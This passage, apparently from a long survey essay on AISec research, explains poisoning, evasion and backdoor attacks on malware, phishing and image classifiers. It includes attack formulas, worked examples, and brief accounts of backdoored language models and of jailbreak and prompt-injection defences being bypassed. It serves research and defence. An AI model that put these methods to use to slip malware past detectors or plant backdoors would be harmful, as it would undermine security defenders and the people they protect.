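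They also tried hiding samples inside an existing cluster, using images of handwritten digits. They altered 100 images of the digit 3 to look slightly more like a 6, and the algorithm grouped them with the 6s. Larger alterations were less successful. At moderate strength, some altered images linked the rest to the 6s, and moving those images closer to the 6s broke the link.

*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) applied the bridging attack to Malheur, a free program that groups malware by behaviour, which Konrad Rieck had helped to create. Malheur runs each file in a closed test environment and records a 1 for each action the file performs and a 0 for each it does not. It then scales every record to the same length, so that programs that perform many actions can be compared with those that perform few.

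An attacker can no longer place a sample exactly halfway between two others, because a program either performs an action or does not. The attacker instead copies one malware sample and adds actions from the other until the copy is about equally far from both. If two programs perform a and b actions and have s in common, the distance between their scaled records is √(2 − 2s/√(ab)). For example, if programs A and B perform eight actions each and share six, they are 0.71 apart, which is more than the cutoff of 0.49 that Malheur used on average in the main experiment. The attacker copies program A and adds the two actions that only program B performs.

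| Actions added to the copy | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 |
| One | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Two | 0.46 | 0.46 |

After the second addition, the copy is within the cutoff distance of both programs, so Malheur puts all three in one cluster. The copy still works as malware because the attacker has removed nothing from it. It has to be malicious, because a company collecting malware might discard a harmless file before clustering.

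The main dataset held 3,131 malware samples collected up to August 2009. The experiment used half to set the cutoff and attacked the clustering of the other half, with results averaged over five random splits. When attack samples made up 2% of the data, the number of clusters fell from 40 to five, and at 5% only one cluster remained. Random additions again had no effect.

The attack did less well on 657 samples from five malware families prominent in 2013. It stopped making progress before it had merged all the clusters, because the remaining bridges were too far from the samples they were meant to join. The paper suggests that this dataset's smaller set of actions may have given the attacker fewer ways to alter a sample, although the difference was small (78 actions against 85). Even so, the attack reached a damage score of 250 on 329 samples. The paper interprets this as 250 changed pairs,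 which seems too low. Its formula defines the score as the square root of the number of changed entries in a table that records whether each pair of samples shares a cluster. A score of 250 would mean that about 62,500 of the table's 108,241 entries had changed, or 58%.

Both papers describe a worst case, in which the attacker knows all the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. The Malheur experiments also switched off a feature that speeds up clustering by using a few typical samples, because it would have required a different attack. Neither paper tested a defence, but the 2013 paper suggests that algorithms based on averages might resist bridging better, because a single pair of close samples would matter less.

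### Changing a program without breaking it

A photograph is still usable after an attacker slightly changes its pixels, but changing one byte of a program can alter an instruction and make the program crash. Altered network traffic must still follow the protocol and carry the attacker's commands, and an altered phishing page must still look like the bank's website. Researchers often calculate an attack as a list of feature values that would fool the detector. Someone must then build a real file or connection with those values, which Biggio and colleagues call the inverse feature-mapping problem.

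This is harder for some objects than for others. In the 2013 clustering experiment, malware could match the desired values by sending more web requests or longer ones. Domain names are also easy to change. Many malware programs find their controllers by generating long lists of domain names and trying them in turn, and defenders train classifiers to recognise such names. An attacker can use almost any other name that is valid and available to register.

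Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, used this freedom to generate names that looked legitimate. They first trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, on a list of a million popular websites. They then rearranged its parts into a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates names and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each improves in response to the other over a series of rounds.

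The team also tested the names on a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees and had no part in the contest. According to *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024), the random forest detected fewer of the names after each round, and the decline levelled off after about three rounds. Anderson and colleagues wanted to know whether training on generated names would prepare other detectors for malware that nobody had seen yet. The survey also describes CharBot, a later and simpler method that evades such classifiers by changing two random characters in a real domain name.

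Network traffic is harder to alter. Novo and Morla (2020), in *Flow-based Detection and Proxy-based Evasion of Encrypted Malware C2 Traffic*, studied the encrypted connections through which attackers control infected machines. A detector cannot read the contents of these connections, so it relies on measurements of each one. They trained a neural network on a public dataset and attacked it with full knowledge of its internals. Most of the altered examples evaded detection when they changed the measurements directly, but far fewer did when they altered the traffic itself by passing it through a proxy, an intermediary that can make a connection longer. Testing a detector only against altered measurements can therefore make it look more vulnerable than it is.

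The researchers also retrained the detector repeatedly on altered examples. Eventually the best version of the detector depended on the attack, and vice versa. How much the retraining helped also depended on which measurements the attacker could change.

At the same edition, Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020) reported on the Robust Malware Detection Challenge. Teams in one track submitted malware they had modified to look harmless, and teams in the other submitted neural networks to detect such files. Neither side knew in advance what it would face, which is closer to real conditions than a test where one team designs both the attack and the defence. Only nine teams took part, so the ranking is weak evidence about which methods are best in general.

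GRAMS, a family of methods, won both tracks. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a tiny change in each input value. The gradient is less useful for programs, because many possible changes to a program are all-or-nothing. GRAMS searches among such changes for a combination that evades the detector and keeps the malware working, then trains the detector on the results. It did better than methods that relied on gradients alone.

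Attackers have more freedom to alter phishing pages, because many different versions of the HTML can produce the same visible page. In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) designed changes to the HTML that preserve both the page's appearance and its malicious function. Their program treats the detector as a black box, submitting altered pages and using the detector's responses to choose the next change. Thirty queries were enough to defeat the leading detectors they tested. Earlier attacks had altered only certain parts of the code and chosen their changes less carefully, so tests based on them had made the detectors look stronger than they were.

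An attacker can also tamper with the detector in advance. D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023), in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!*, tried to plant backdoors in two neural networks for malware detection by contributing files to the networks' regular updates. A fixed sequence of bytes worked as a trigger on both networks when the attacker could also falsify the files' labels. Without falsified labels, it worked poorly even when 30% or more of the update was poisoned.

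They then built a subtler trigger from a pattern in the network's internal representation of a file. Many different byte sequences can produce the same pattern, so a defender has no fixed sequence to search for. An attacker who knew the network completely needed to poison only 32 of 32,000 files, or 0.1%, for the trigger to work every time. Neither of the two defences they tested reliably found the backdoor. The attack's success depended on how much the attacker knew about the network, and a company can keep much of that information secret.

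The difficulty of altering programs can also help defenders. Many attackers leave a program's working code alone and either overwrite one stretch of the file or add bytes to the end. Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Certified Robustness of Static Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors against Patch and Append Attacks*, built a detector with a provable limit on the effect of such changes. It cuts a file into equal-sized chunks, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote.

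Suppose a file has 100 chunks and the detector labels 70 of them malicious. An attacker who overwrites 19 chunks can change at most 19 votes, so at least 51 chunks are still labeled malicious and the verdict stands, whatever the new bytes are. An attacker who adds material to the end needs at least 40 new chunks to produce a tie. In tests on BODMAS, a public malware collection, the detector resisted several known attacks better than an ordinary classifier did. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who makes small changes throughout the file, because these could affect every chunk. It also does not ensure that the original verdict is correct, since a file wrongly labeled harmless may have a majority that is just as hard to overturn.

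### Why test scores can flatter a detector

AISec authors have repeatedly argued that the datasets and tests researchers use make detectors look better than they are. The 2013 warning about random cross-validation was an early example.

Smith, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Gap*, reviewed the public malware datasets and found that they contained little information about what the malware does. Researchers had therefore concentrated on telling malware from harmless files, although analysts also need to know how a malicious file behaves. The team added behaviour labels from analysts' published reports and trained a model to predict the behaviour of a malware family that was not in its training data. The model's accuracy was between 57% and 84%, no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

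Models can also learn accidental patterns. In *Broken Promises*, Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023) studied a related task, detecting security flaws in source code. They found that current models relied on features that happened to accompany flaws in the training data, and that this reliance caused performance losses of up to 30%.

Testing on later data is the most direct way to address drift. For *Quo Vadis* (2022), Dmitrijs Trizna obtained more than 100,000 recent files from a security company, at least ten times as many as related studies of malware behaviour had used. Trizna ran them in an emulator, which imitates part of Windows and is much faster than a full virtual machine. Separate neural networks analysed different aspects of each file, including its location on the computer and its behaviour, and a further model combined their outputs. On test files dating from three months after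 the training files, the combined model detected more malware than the best existing model, especially at very low false-alarm rates. It sometimes detected malware that none of the separate networks had scored highly.

Testing a malware detector on later data can show that it has become worse, but not why. *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (Chow, Kan and colleagues, 2023) developed a method for finding the causes and applied it to a widely used dataset of Android apps. Most of the decline in the detectors' performance was due to two malware families that became much more common during the period the dataset covers.

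For example, suppose a detector catches 30% of one family and 95% of all other malware. When that family makes up 2% of malware, the overall detection rate is 94%. If its share rises to 40%, the rate falls to 69%, even though the detector detects each family as well as before. The finding weakens conclusions that other researchers had drawn from the same dataset. A detector that appears to resist drift may just handle those two families well, and the next two families to spread may be different.

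A team can retrain an outdated detector, but somebody has to label the new examples. dblp's listing of the 2021 proceedings, *14th AISec@CCS 2021* (2021), includes two papers on this subject with several authors in common. *INSOMNIA* is about making network intrusion detectors robust to drift, and *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* is about updating a malware detector without newly labelled examples. Retraining a detector on its own classifications is risky, because its mistakes can become training data for the next version.

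Most of these papers study either drift or deliberate evasion, but a deployed detector faces both. *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (2024), by Giovanni Apruzzese, Aurore Fass and Fabio Pierazzi, examines the two together in network intrusion detection. An attacker usually cannot tell how out of date a detector is. A change that would evade a newly trained detector may be unnecessary against an old one, or may have a different effect.

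Apruzzese also co-wrote *E-PhishGEN* with five others. The paper aimed to open up new research on detecting phishing emails, and it won the workshop's best paper award in 2025. It was the only paper that year on phishing, the workshop's oldest problem, while at least eight were on language models.

### Helping analysts and responding to attacks

Other AISec researchers aimed to save analysts' time, which a tool can do without being right in every case. Analysts often describe a malware family with Yara rules, which list patterns of bytes to search for. *Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering* (Raff, Zak and colleagues, 2020) presented a program that builds these rules from sequences of eight or more bytes that occur together in a family's files. Its rules sometimes matched or surpassed those of human experts, and tests by working analysts suggested it could cut the time they spent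 writing rules by 44% to 86%.

Clustering also returned in *Context-Based Clustering to Mitigate Phishing Attacks* (Saka, Vaniea and Kökciyan, 2022), this time to group phishing emails that people had reported, so that a support team could deal with all the messages from one scam together. The researchers compared three algorithms on real emails and found the approach promising. Attackers can send such messages too, so the bridging attacks of 2013 and 2014 are a reason to test these systems against deliberate interference.

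In *AVScan2Vec*, Joyce, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for related files in very large malware collections by processing virus scanners' reports instead of the malware itself. Antivirus companies can hold more than a billion malicious files, and the reports about a file are about a hundred times smaller than the average file. The team trained a neural network to turn these reports into short lists of numbers, which a computer can compare quickly.

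Other papers moved from detecting intrusions to responding to them, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. Applebaum, Dennler and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Automated to Autonomous Cyber Defense*, trained simple defensive programs in a range of simulated networks and found that no single version was best in all of them. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, studied a difficulty particular to security, where a defender mostly receives occasional penalties for failure and few rewards for progress. They found that the size of the penalties strongly affected what the programs learned.

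### A smaller part of the programme

Judged by title and abstract, four of the 11 papers in 2020 were mainly about spam, phishing, malware, botnets or intrusion detection, as were five of 21 in 2023, two of 18 in 2024 and one of 24 in 2025. Their share fell at first because the workshop grew, and then because fewer such papers appeared. They were not a majority in 2008 either. These numbers are small, and a broader definition would add three papers from 2025, on suspicious logins, fraud in cryptocurrency payments and incident response planning.

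AISec's 2026 call for papers still lists spam, phishing, intrusion and malware. The morning poster session on AI for security had 15 papers, compared with 24 in the afternoon session on the security of AI. The morning's prize went to *Hacking Back the AI Hacker*, by Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese, which presents a new kind of intrusion defence. It uses prompt injection to defend against attacks that a language model carries out.

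## What did the deep-learning papers show about evasion and poisoning?

Attackers can alter images more freely than programs, because people do not notice if thousands of pixels each become very slightly lighter or darker. In 2013 teams led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy used this freedom to make neural networks mislabel images. Other researchers soon produced such adversarial examples for nearly every task that relied on deep neural networks, which have many layers.

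The tenth AISec, in Dallas in 2017, had a session on deep learning. Of the 11 full papers that year, dblp's *10th AISec@CCS 2017* lists four in that session and two in a session on defence against poisoning.

### Searching for an adversarial example

An image classifier with ten classes computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the ten logits into probabilities. An attacker who has the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can calculate the gradient, which measures how small changes to each pixel affect the scores. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that most favors a wrong label, and repeats the process until the label changes.

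Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, had published one of the strongest attacks of this kind earlier in 2017. At AISec, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used it to test ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Given an image x and a target class t, the attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(highest other logit − logit of t, −κ).

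The first term is the squared distance between the two images, which keeps the change small. The second measures how far the network is from choosing the target class. Suppose a picture of a 3 has a logit of 12 for "3", 7 for "8" and less for every other digit. If the attacker wants the label 8, ℓ starts at 12 − 7 = 5 and reaches zero when the logit for 8 equals the highest of the others. With κ = 0, ℓ falls no further, and the rest of the search can go towards making the change smaller. With κ = 4, the search continues until the logit for 8 is 4 higher than any other, which gives an image that is more likely to fool other networks too.

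The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its old label, while a value that is too large changes the label but also changes the image too much. The attack therefore tries several values of c and narrows the range.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Most attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers had begun trying to detect and reject these images. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers on two standard datasets, MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes).

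They tested the detectors against attackers with different knowledge. The first attacker does not know the detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The second knows everything about the detector, including its weights, and tries to fool both it and the classifier. The third knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data, so this attacker trains a copy on similar data and attacks the copy. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that images made to fool one network also fool another.

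The table gives the main results for the first two attackers. Distances are averages on a scale where turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1. Without a detector, the average distance was 2.05 for the main MNIST network.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false positives | Always succeeded; MNIST distance 2.26 |
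| Separate network trained on altered images | Caught 98% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, as above | Always succeeded; MNIST distance 2.31 |
| Network attached to the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false positives | Succeeded; CIFAR-10 distance up 34%, still invisible |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| Classifier restricted to the first principal components | Not tested separately | Easier to fool than an ordinary image network |
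| Principal components of inner layers | False positives of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 | No need to test |
| Statistical test on a whole set of images | Missed sets of 100 (MNIST) and 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | No need to test |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded; MNIST distance 3.81 |
| Variation under random changes to the network | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time; MNIST distance 3.68 |
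| Blurring the image first | Undid 80% of barely successful attacks | Succeeded with no extra distance |

The fourth detector shows how a dataset can mislead researchers. It relied on the observation that adversarial examples differ from natural images in their later principal components, which was true on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels. MNIST digits are surrounded by a black border, so these pixels are nearly always exactly zero in natural images, and the attacks had made them slightly brighter. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared on that dataset.

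Carlini and Wagner combined a classifier and a separate detector into one function so that they could fool both at once. The function adds "detected" as an eleventh class, with a logit of (1 + d) times the highest ordinary logit, where d is the detector's output and is positive when the detector flags the input. If the highest ordinary logit is 10 and d is 0.3, the logit for "detected" is 13, so the function outputs "detected". If d is −0.3, that logit is 7, and the function outputs the ordinary class instead. The existing attack can then target the whole system as a single network.

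This approach failed against the ninth detector, which uses dropout, a technique that switches off a random part of the network each time it runs. The detector runs the network repeatedly (30 times in these tests) and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. The combined attack still set off the alarm 60% of the time, so a test that ended there would have made the defence look successful. The detector measured variation in the probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c suited the search. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them would give the target label. This attack worked 98% of the time.

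Dropout was nevertheless the best of the ten defences. On CIFAR-10, an attacker had to change an image about five times as much to evade it, although people still could not notice the change. Carlini and Wagner called it the only defence they had not completely broken, and thought randomness was the most promising direction for future work.

For the third kind of attacker, they split the MNIST training data between attacker and defender. When the defender's network had no defense, images made on the attacker's network also fooled it 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.1 from the originals. When both networks had the extra "adversarial" class, the success rate was the same and the average distance was 5.3. Attackers had to change images much more because they lacked the defender's network, but the detector barely increased the change needed.

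The paper ends with advice for anyone proposing a defence. Researchers should use the strongest known attacks, since several detectors had looked good only against quick, weak ones. They should also design an attack specifically for their own defence and show that it fails. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector, so they should report how many adversarial examples it catches at a false positive rate of 1%. They should test on more than MNIST. They should also publish their code, which was unavailable for seven of the ten detectors.

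The advice also applied to *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, which Valentina Zantedeschi, Maria-Irina Nicolae and Ambrish Rawat presented in the same session. Their defence made networks less sensitive by limiting the output of each unit and adding random noise to the training images. Later that month, Carlini and Wagner reported that they could defeat it with only slightly larger changes to the images.

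### Attacking a network through its answers

Owners of commercial systems rarely publish their models' weights, so an outside attacker cannot calculate a gradient directly. In most earlier black-box attacks, the attacker queried the target, trained a substitute network to imitate its answers, and attacked the substitute in the hope that the resulting images would also fool the target. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could estimate the gradient from the target's own answers, without training a substitute.

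The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which uses only a function's values and not its derivatives. The attacker raises one pixel value by a tiny amount h, queries the network, lowers the value by h instead, and queries again. If f is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, the slope for that pixel value is roughly

(f with the value raised − f with the value lowered) / 2h.

The team set h to 0.0001. For example, if f is 2.0003 after the increase and 2.0001 after the decrease, the slope is 0.0002/0.0002 = 1. For f, they adapted Carlini and Wagner's formula. They replaced the logits, which an outsider cannot obtain, with logarithms of the probabilities the network returns. The logarithms matter because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability.

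The difficulty is the number of queries. Inception-v3, a large network for recognising 1,000 kinds of object, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. Estimating one full gradient takes two queries per value, or 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query, that takes about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

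At each step, Chen and colleagues use 256 queries to estimate the gradient for just 128 values, then update only those. For large images, they also search for a coarse 32-by-32-pixel pattern of changes and enlarge it to cover the whole picture, which leaves 3,072 values to adjust. If the coarse pattern stops improving, they switch to a finer one of 64 by 64 and later 128 by 128. With the finer patterns, they choose values more often from regions where earlier changes were large, which tend to be near the main object.

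The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the two small datasets. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the specific wrong label the attacker chose.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack with full access | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
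| ZOO | 100 | 98.9 | 100 | 96.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack on a substitute | 33.3 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 5.3 |
| Fast one-step attack on a substitute | 40.6 | 7.5 | 76.1 | 11.5 |

On Inception-v3, untargeted attacks succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, compared with 100% for an attacker with full access to the network. The changes were about three times as large but still invisible. Each attack ran for up to 1,500 steps, or about 384,000 queries, which is fewer than it takes to estimate one full gradient. The team tried a targeted attack on only one image, which they chose because it was hard, and made the network label a bagel as a grand piano. That attack took more than four hours and failed without the gradual move to finer patterns.

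ZOO had higher success rates than attacks using substitutes, but it can need far more queries. An attacker can train a substitute with a few thousand queries and then use it on any number of images, whereas ZOO may need hundreds of thousands for each image. The owner of an online service could notice that many queries, or charge for them. Tu and colleagues, including several of ZOO's inventors, later reported in *AutoZOOM* (2018) that they had cut the average number of queries by at least 93%. ZOO also needs the network's probabilities, which a service could hide. Hiding them turned out to be weak protection, because Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2018), found adversarial examples using only the final label.

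### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The first poisoning attacks, such as the Berkeley group's dictionary attack on a spam filter, each exploited the workings of one particular learner. A more general method is to calculate the most harmful training point, which involves two nested problems. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the point that makes the trained model err most on a separate set of untampered examples. To measure a point's harm, the attacker has to solve the inner problem of training the model on data that include it.

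Trying many points and retraining each time would take far too long. A gradient would show which way to move the point, but calculating it requires knowing how the trained weights would change if the point moved slightly. Earlier attacks, including the one by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on support vector machines, relied on training reaching the exact minimum of the loss. The gradient of the loss is zero there, and it must still be zero after the point has moved and the model has adjusted, which gives a system of equations for the change in the weights.

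For a model with p weights, solving that system directly takes memory proportional to p² and time proportional to p³. A modest image network with 450,000 weights would need a table of about 200 billion numbers, which would take up about 800 gigabytes. Researchers can avoid storing the table, but the method still assumes that training has almost exactly reached a minimum of the training loss, and people who train deep networks usually stop well before that.

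Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, replaced exact training with a fixed number of training steps, between 60 and 200 in their experiments on simpler models. They worked backwards through these steps to find how the poisoning point had affected the final weights. To avoid storing the weights after every step, they started from the final weights and recovered the earlier ones by undoing each update in turn, so the memory required does not grow with the number of steps. The time required grows linearly with the number of steps.

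They also extended the older taxonomy, which assumed two labels, to problems with many classes. An attacker may want any error or a specific one, such as an 8 being classified as a 3.

The method worked well on simple models. In tests on spam and on ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment), the training sets had only 100 examples. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rates of two linear classifiers on spam rose as high as 30%, and a small neural network with ten hidden units reached 25%. On handwritten digits, poisoning less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error rate of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. In the attack aimed at causing one specific error, poisoning less than 4% of the data raised the share of 8s that the model misread from about 20% to 50%.

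The only experiment on a deep network was much less successful. Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoned images to 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. The error rate of the network, which had over 450,000 weights, rose slightly, but not significantly. Ten images computed for logistic regression raised that model's error rate from 2% to 4.3%, but images made to poison logistic regression had no effect on the deep network.

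The team had shown that an attacker could calculate poison for all the layers of a deep network, but not that the poison did much damage. They suggested that deep networks might be more resistant to poisoning, but said that they had not tested this thoroughly. The experiment was too small to answer the question, because it used few images, three digits and only five random splits of the data.

### Regression that discards the poison

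In *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, Liu, Li and colleagues studied what a defender can guarantee without knowing which training points are poisoned. Linear regression predicts a number, rather than a class, as a weighted sum of the features. When there are many features, analysts often first use principal component analysis to reduce them to a few main directions. An attacker can corrupt either this reduction or the regression itself.

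The main assumption is that the honest data lie close to a space with a small number of dimensions, k, even if each example has hundreds of features. In the honest data, the value to be predicted is a linear function of the features plus random noise. The attacker knows the defender's algorithm, can study the n honest examples, and can add at most n₁ examples of any kind. The defender knows k and has at least a lower estimate of n. Earlier guarantees had also required the features to be independent and to have very little variance, conditions that real data seldom meet.

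Even with these assumptions, a defender cannot resist some attacks. Suppose 100 honest points lie on a plane, and 70 of them lie on one line. An attacker can choose a different plane through the same line and place 30 points on it. Each plane now contains 100 points, and the defender cannot tell which is honest. If the attacker adds only 29 points, the honest plane has more points and the defender can identify it. Liu and colleagues proved that this kind of count gives the exact limit when the features contain no noise, and found a corresponding condition for noisy features.

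After the defender has found the right space, the second stage is trimmed regression, which fits a line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to the n of the n + n₁ examples that match it best and ignores the rest. A poisoned example can affect the result only if it fits about as well as the unpoisoned ones, and then it cannot move the line very far.

The guarantee limits the expected squared difference between the predictions of the learned model and those of the true one. With high probability it is at most a constant times

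σ² × (1 + 1/√(1 − γ))²,

where σ measures the noise in the honest values and γ is n₁/n, the ratio of poisoned to honest examples. At γ = 0.5 the limit is only 46% higher than with no poison, and at γ = 0.9 it is a little over four times as high. If there is no noise, the poison has no effect on the model at all as long as it is outnumbered.

This guarantee applies to an algorithm that nobody could run on a real dataset, because it has to consider every possible choice of n examples, and there are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose even 100 examples from 120. The practical version starts with a random choice, then repeatedly fits a model to the chosen examples and keeps the n examples with the smallest errors, until the choice stops changing. It may produce a poor answer, although the team found that it usually came close to the best one.

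The practical version did very well in tests. The most realistic test used web traffic from a large company to predict which internet domains were malicious, with training data from February, March and July 2015 and later data from August for testing. Ordinary regression became much less accurate once the attacker had added about 4,000 poisoned examples to a dataset of 18,000. The trimmed version remained almost perfectly accurate until the attacker had added more than 10,000.

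However, this test was incomplete by Carlini and Wagner's standard. Liu and colleagues tested the first stage with poison designed to be hard for their own method, but in the web traffic test they used an existing attack on ordinary linear models. Their proof covers an attacker who knows about the trimming, but only for the slow algorithm.

The paper won the workshop's best paper award for 2017. Alina Oprea's publication list at Northeastern University and the university's *Awards and achievements of Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute faculty* both record the prize.

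Several of the researchers soon developed the idea further with Biggio. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) presented stronger attacks on linear regression, including a fast one that needs little knowledge of the training process. It also proposed a trimming defence called TRIM. Oprea explains in a set of slides that knowing the right model would make it easy to find the unpoisoned points, and vice versa. Neither is known at the start, so TRIM has to estimate both together. In 2021 Wen, Zhao and colleagues, including Oprea, found an attack that caused larger errors with the same amount of poisoned data, and proposed a defence that improved on TRIM.

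### Poison that waits for a trigger

Later research partly overturned the impression that deep networks resist poisoning. Raising a network's overall error rate remained difficult, but attacks aimed at particular inputs worked much better. *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) showed that adding a single, correctly labelled training image could make a network misclassify one chosen test image when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. When the victim retrained the whole network, the attack needed about 50 such images.

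A backdoor also leaves a model's ordinary performance intact. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, of New York University, trained a network that classified American road signs correctly but labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it carried a certain sticker. They called such networks BadNets. Their work won best attack paper at a machine learning security workshop that December, according to NYU's *Best attack paper award at NIPS ML'Sec17*.

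Many later backdoors also used an added object or pattern as the trigger, so defenders looked for such patterns. At the 2022 AISec, Tong Wu and colleagues presented *Just Rotate it*, in which the trigger is the object's angle. The attacker rotates a small number of training images by a chosen angle and gives them a wrong label. The model then works normally on upright objects but makes the attacker's chosen error on rotated ones, so an attacker can trigger the error in the real world just by turning an object. The attack worked on image classifiers and on object detectors, which also locate objects within a picture.

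One obvious defence is data augmentation, in which the defender adds altered copies of the training images, including rotated ones, with their correct labels. Wu and colleagues tested the standard forms of augmentation and four defences designed against backdoors, and found none consistently effective.

Larger networks and datasets have not removed the problem of poisoning. In 2025 Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. The backdoor in the main experiments only made the models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that more harmful behaviour would be equally easy to plant.

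### Testing against attackers who know the defence

Carlini and Wagner's central advice has held up better than the defences they tested. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they and Anish Athalye examined nine new defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven depended on making the gradient hard to calculate or useless to follow, which stopped standard attacks without making the network more robust. The team broke six of these completely and one partly. To attack the defences that relied on randomness, the team averaged over many random versions and searched for an image that fooled them all, much as in the attack on dropout.

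Papers proposing new defences then began to include tests with adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it, but many of these tests were weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, circumvented 13 published defences whose papers had attempted such tests. Each defence needed an attack designed for it. Researchers who propose a defence also have little incentive to search hard for an attack that would undermine their own paper.

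Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) later gave a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Anyone with a reliable detector for changes up to a certain size could, in principle, turn it into a classifier that labels images correctly despite changes half that size. The conversion would take an impractical amount of computing, but an excellent detector would still imply a breakthrough in classification. Researchers should therefore be as suspicious of a claim to have built such a detector as they would be of a claim to have made that breakthrough.

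Defenses against poisoning could also fail against attacks designed to evade them. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), by a team that overlapped with Muñoz-González's, proposed removing unusual training points before training. This works when the poisoned points are not disguised as normal data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks that disguise them. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% even with such defenses in place.

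By 2025 researchers were using adaptive attackers to test defences for language models too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them in over 90% of attempts. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks hardly ever succeeded.

Some critics accepted the need for adaptive testing but doubted that invisible changes to images were the right thing to test. Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers need to keep a picture almost identical to an existing one. For example, someone evading a filter for banned images can crop the picture, add a border or start with a different one. On this view, the tiny distances in the 2017 papers measure how fragile a network is, but a network that passed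 such a test could still be easy to attack. The ten detectors are still inadequate by this standard, because a defence that fails against tiny changes will also fail when the attacker has more freedom.

### Guarantees and their limits

Adversarial training has survived repeated testing better than most defences. The defender generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. This reduces errors under attack but doesn't eliminate them. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best networks labelled nearly 100% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, while their own best network labelled about 74% correctly under a standard set of attacks.

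Since any test can miss a better attack, other researchers looked for proofs. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues applied this approach to detection in *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection*, at the 2020 AISec. They trained a network to keep its internal signals within set limits on ordinary images. An image that pushes a signal past its limit raises an alarm. They could guarantee detection only for changes up to a certain size, and only if the training data and the ordinary images in later use came from the same distribution. Concept drift undermines that assumption. They reported few false alarms and little extra computing.

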